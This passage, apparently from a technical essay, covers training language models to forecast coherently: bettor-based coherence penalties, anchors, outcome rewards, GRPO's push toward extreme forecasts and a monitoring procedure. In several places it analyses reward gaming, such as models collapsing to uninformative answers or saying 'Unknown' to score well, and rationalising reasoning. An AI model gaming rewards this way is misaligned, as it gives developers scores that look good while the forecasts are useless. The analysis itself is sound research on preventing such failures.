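With λ = 0.3 and both terms, 8 of 10 runs were stable, exactly the number required. Of the other two, one got clearly worse and one scored 0.840 on chained comparisons, below the threshold of 0.85. Coherence also improved on a type of check not included in training, which tests that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. Violations of this rule fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, while the control's rose to 0.020.

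### What the anchor and the bettor each contribute

The "anchor only" column comes from a test that removed the bettor and kept everything else the same. On negations, the anchor alone reduced the control's violation by a factor of 2.4, because the model had learned from it the right answers to claims and their negations separately. Adding the bettor reduced the violation by a further factor of about 80. Between question formats, the whole improvement came from the bettor. Training needs both terms, because the anchor prevents collapse and the bettor makes the model's answers agree across formats.

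Dragonevskiy also tried moving the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. This raised accuracy on negation pairs from 0.527 to 0.612 but lowered it on pairs of formats from 0.500 to 0.468. The drop is consistent with the theorem, which concerns squared error, not the share of answers on the right side of 0.5. Suppose a model gives 0.55 and 0.35 to a true statement in two formats. Moving both to 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605, but it puts both answers on the wrong side of 0.5, where only the second was before.

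The bettor in these experiments was given the exact relations between answers. To test whether a bettor could learn them, Dragonevskiy trained a small neural network to bet on four genuine relations and four false ones, without labeling which were genuine. By the end, the network placed about 75% of its stakes on the genuine relations, up from about half, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as in the earlier experiments. However, the model's accuracy on chained comparisons fell to 0.735 and varied widely between runs.

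The same settings worked less well for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Violations on negations fell to zero, but one run in four collapsed, with 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability requirement. Halving λ to 0.15 or raising μ to 0.8 kept all the new runs healthy. Two runs per setting are too few to show that either change fixes the problem, though it makes sense that a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor would help. In a replication with Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the method again cut violations without reducing accuracy, and 5 of 6 runs were stable.

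Even before training, the 7B model was nearly certain in its answers and had almost no measured violations. The 3B model behaved similarly, while the 1.5B model gave more moderate answers. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent gain in coherence with size is "confident degeneration". A developer who trains such a model to reduce its violations may therefore be starting with a partly collapsed model, and the penalty will not reveal this.

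These results come from one author's preprint, which has been reviewed only by simulated referees built from language models. Dragonevskiy recorded the success criteria in dated files but did not deposit them with an outside registry. The trained models had at most 7 billion parameters. Reading probabilities from the first word of each answer caused several errors, one of which inverted the answers in an early run. The statements came from fixed templates and concerned facts such as capitals and mountain heights, whose truth was already settled, so the experiments do not show that the method improves forecasts of future events.

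### Penalties that need no labels

In August 2026, Andrews proposed using the bettor's guaranteed profit as a training penalty, which requires no outcomes or human judgments. The linear program that computes this profit also returns her stake on each answer, which can be used to reduce the profit. A small increase in an answer lowers her profit by the increase times her stake, where a sale counts as a negative stake. Against answers of 0.5 and 0.6, she sells half a ticket on each, so lowering either answer by 0.01 lowers her profit by 0.005. Lowering both equally until her profit is zero gives 0.45 and 0.55, the nearest coherent answers. She has no guaranteed profit against a coherent forecast, so the penalty leaves it unchanged, even if it is uninformative.

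Andrews suggests using a second model to propose new sets of events based on where earlier penalties were high. He also suggests wording each problem in several ways, so that the penalties also cover answers that change with the phrasing. He describes similar penalties for choices between goods and between investments, where theorems guarantee that a model without violations acts as if it had a consistent set of preferences. He ran no training experiments, and he presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

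Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 stock questions in one query. They therefore propose rewarding a model for thinking through related events even when someone asks about only one of them. Training could score the steps of the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, or it could give a single reward to a whole group of related answers. The linear program could compute this reward exactly, which might make training less noisy than using a reward estimated by another trained model.

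They did not test these ideas either. A reward based only on the coherence of the group of forecasts would be highest for the equal-worlds forecaster and for a table of historical frequencies. A model that works through the related events would need probabilities for them, and counting the possible outcomes is an easy way to get them. The reward for coherence therefore has to be combined with one that depends on what happened.

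### Training on outcomes

Developers already train language models to forecast by rewarding them for accuracy on settled questions. In the system that *FutureWorld* (2026) describes, the reward for a forecast is minus its squared error, and an answer that is not a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward. After eight days of training, the developers tested each day's version of the model on the same 500 questions, and accuracy generally improved from day to day.

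*AlphaBet* (2026) gives the theoretical argument for such rewards. Under a strictly proper score, maximizing the expected reward is the same as minimizing the average distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *AlphaBet* also rewards answers in the right format, which does not change the best forecast as long as some model can both forecast optimally and follow the format.

An uninformative forecaster incurs no coherence penalty, but it gets a lower reward on outcomes than an informed one. In the running example, where the reward is minus the Brier score, the informed forecaster gets −0.15, the base-rate forecaster −0.24 and the constant-half forecaster −0.25. A forecaster that answers 0 or 1 at random gets −0.50, which is better than the −1 for an invalid answer.

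A forecaster that always answers one half has a squared error of 0.25 on every yes-or-no question. This is a common reference point, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes it as the score of an unskilled predictor. The number depends on how developers compute the score. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) adds up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes of a question, so a forecaster that treats *K* outcomes as equally likely scores 1 − 1/*K*, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question and 0.9 for one with ten outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* also measures improvement over the market's forecast at the time, which is zero for a forecaster that copies the market.

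A reward based on outcomes gives an uninformative forecaster a lower score than an informed one, but it may not help a model that has already collapsed to giving the same forecast every time. *FutureWorld* uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model always answers 0.5, all its answers score the same, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce until some of the answers vary.

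GRPO can also make forecasts too extreme. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half of a model's answers are 0.6 and half are 0.8. Both answers have the same expected Brier score because they are equally far from 0.7. But the standard version of GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group, which removes the size of the differences and keeps only which answer was closer to the outcome. The answer of 0.8 is closer whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training favours it. For the same reason, training favours 0.9 over 0.8, and so on towards 1.

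Something similar has happened in practice, though not necessarily for this reason. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5% to 10% but risked pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data. It treats such forecasts as a sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly, and suggests ending training early. A model that sees the same settled question many times can also learn the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that justifies that outcome.

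When a model must name an answer, such as the winner of an election, and state its confidence, it can also give an empty forecast by answering "Unknown". In the simplest version of a Brier reward, answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0, the maximum. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated honestly with 0.1 confidence, scores −0.09 on average, so "Unknown" scores higher. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raises the guess's average to 0.01, slightly above "Unknown". *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that a reward combining accuracy and the Brier score worked best of the three it compared. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples and otherwise made low-confidence guesses on hard questions. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers used the Brier score alone.

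Training on outcomes can also make a model more coherent. According to Andrews, violations on the benchmark of Paleka and colleagues fell in that study although the reward did not include consistency. This fits the theorem, since incoherence always reduces accuracy, though often only slightly. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a claim and its negation lose only 0.0025 per question, while an honest forecast of 0.7 scores −0.09 or −0.49 depending on a single outcome. A coherence penalty detects the same violation exactly from the two answers, so developers have a reason to combine it with training on outcomes.

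### A training procedure

The anchor should consist of settled questions scored by a proper scoring rule. These should be of the same kind as the open questions and look like them, or the model could be accurate on the settled questions and guess on the open ones. The anchor should include negations and compound questions, because anchoring only plain claims may not keep the other forecasts accurate. Outcomes should come from after the model's training cutoff, and the developer should use each question only a few times, so that the model can't memorize the answers.

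The weight on the coherence penalty should be small enough that the model would lose more by collapsing to base rates than it would gain. The informed forecaster that overstates every negation by 0.05 has an average Brier score of 0.151 and loses 0.025 to the bettor. If the developer minimizes the Brier score plus λ times the bettor's profit, the base-rate forecaster scores better than the informed one once λ exceeds about 3.6. With violations four times as large and a similar Brier score, this would happen at a λ of about 0.9. Correcting the negations is better than either at any λ, but training doesn't always find the best solution. A developer can therefore begin with a small λ and raise it as the violations fall.

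During training, the developer should regularly test the model on settled questions held out from the anchor. Besides the arbitrage profit and the Brier score, it helps to track how much the answers vary, how far they are from 0.5, and how much they change when the model reads relevant evidence. In the running example, these measurements would look as follows for a healthy model and four kinds of failure.

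| State of the model | Arbitrage profit | Variance of answers | Informativeness | Brier score | Movement on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Collapsed to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Collapsed to the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Certain at random | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pushed to extremes | 0 | 0.216 | 0.79 | 0.184 | 0.22 |

If variance and movement both fall, this indicates that the model is collapsing to 0.5 or the base rate. The developer should return to an earlier version of the model and lower λ or strengthen the anchor, since a model that always gives the same answer may get no signal from further training. If informativeness rises while the Brier score worsens, this indicates unfounded certainty. The developer can recalibrate the model or stop training earlier if it still responds to evidence, but if it doesn't,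 the anchor is too weak.

The rule for choosing which version of the model to keep can also favor uninformative forecasts. Dragonevskiy saved the version with the lowest sum of the error rate on facts, the violation on negations and the profit between formats. For the untrained 1.5B model, the averages in the table sum to about 0.78. A model that answers 0.5 to everything scores better, at about 0.5, because it has an error rate of about 0.5 and no violations. It is safer to discard every version whose Brier score on the held-out questions is worse than the starting model's, and then choose the most coherent of the rest.

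Developers should also keep some coherence checks and some wordings out of training. In the Phi-3.5 experiment, the median violation was 0.0000076 for the negation phrase used in training and 0.0052 for an unfamiliar one. The latter is still small, and far below the control's 0.126, but a developer who tested only the familiar phrase would have underestimated the violation for the unfamiliar one several hundredfold.
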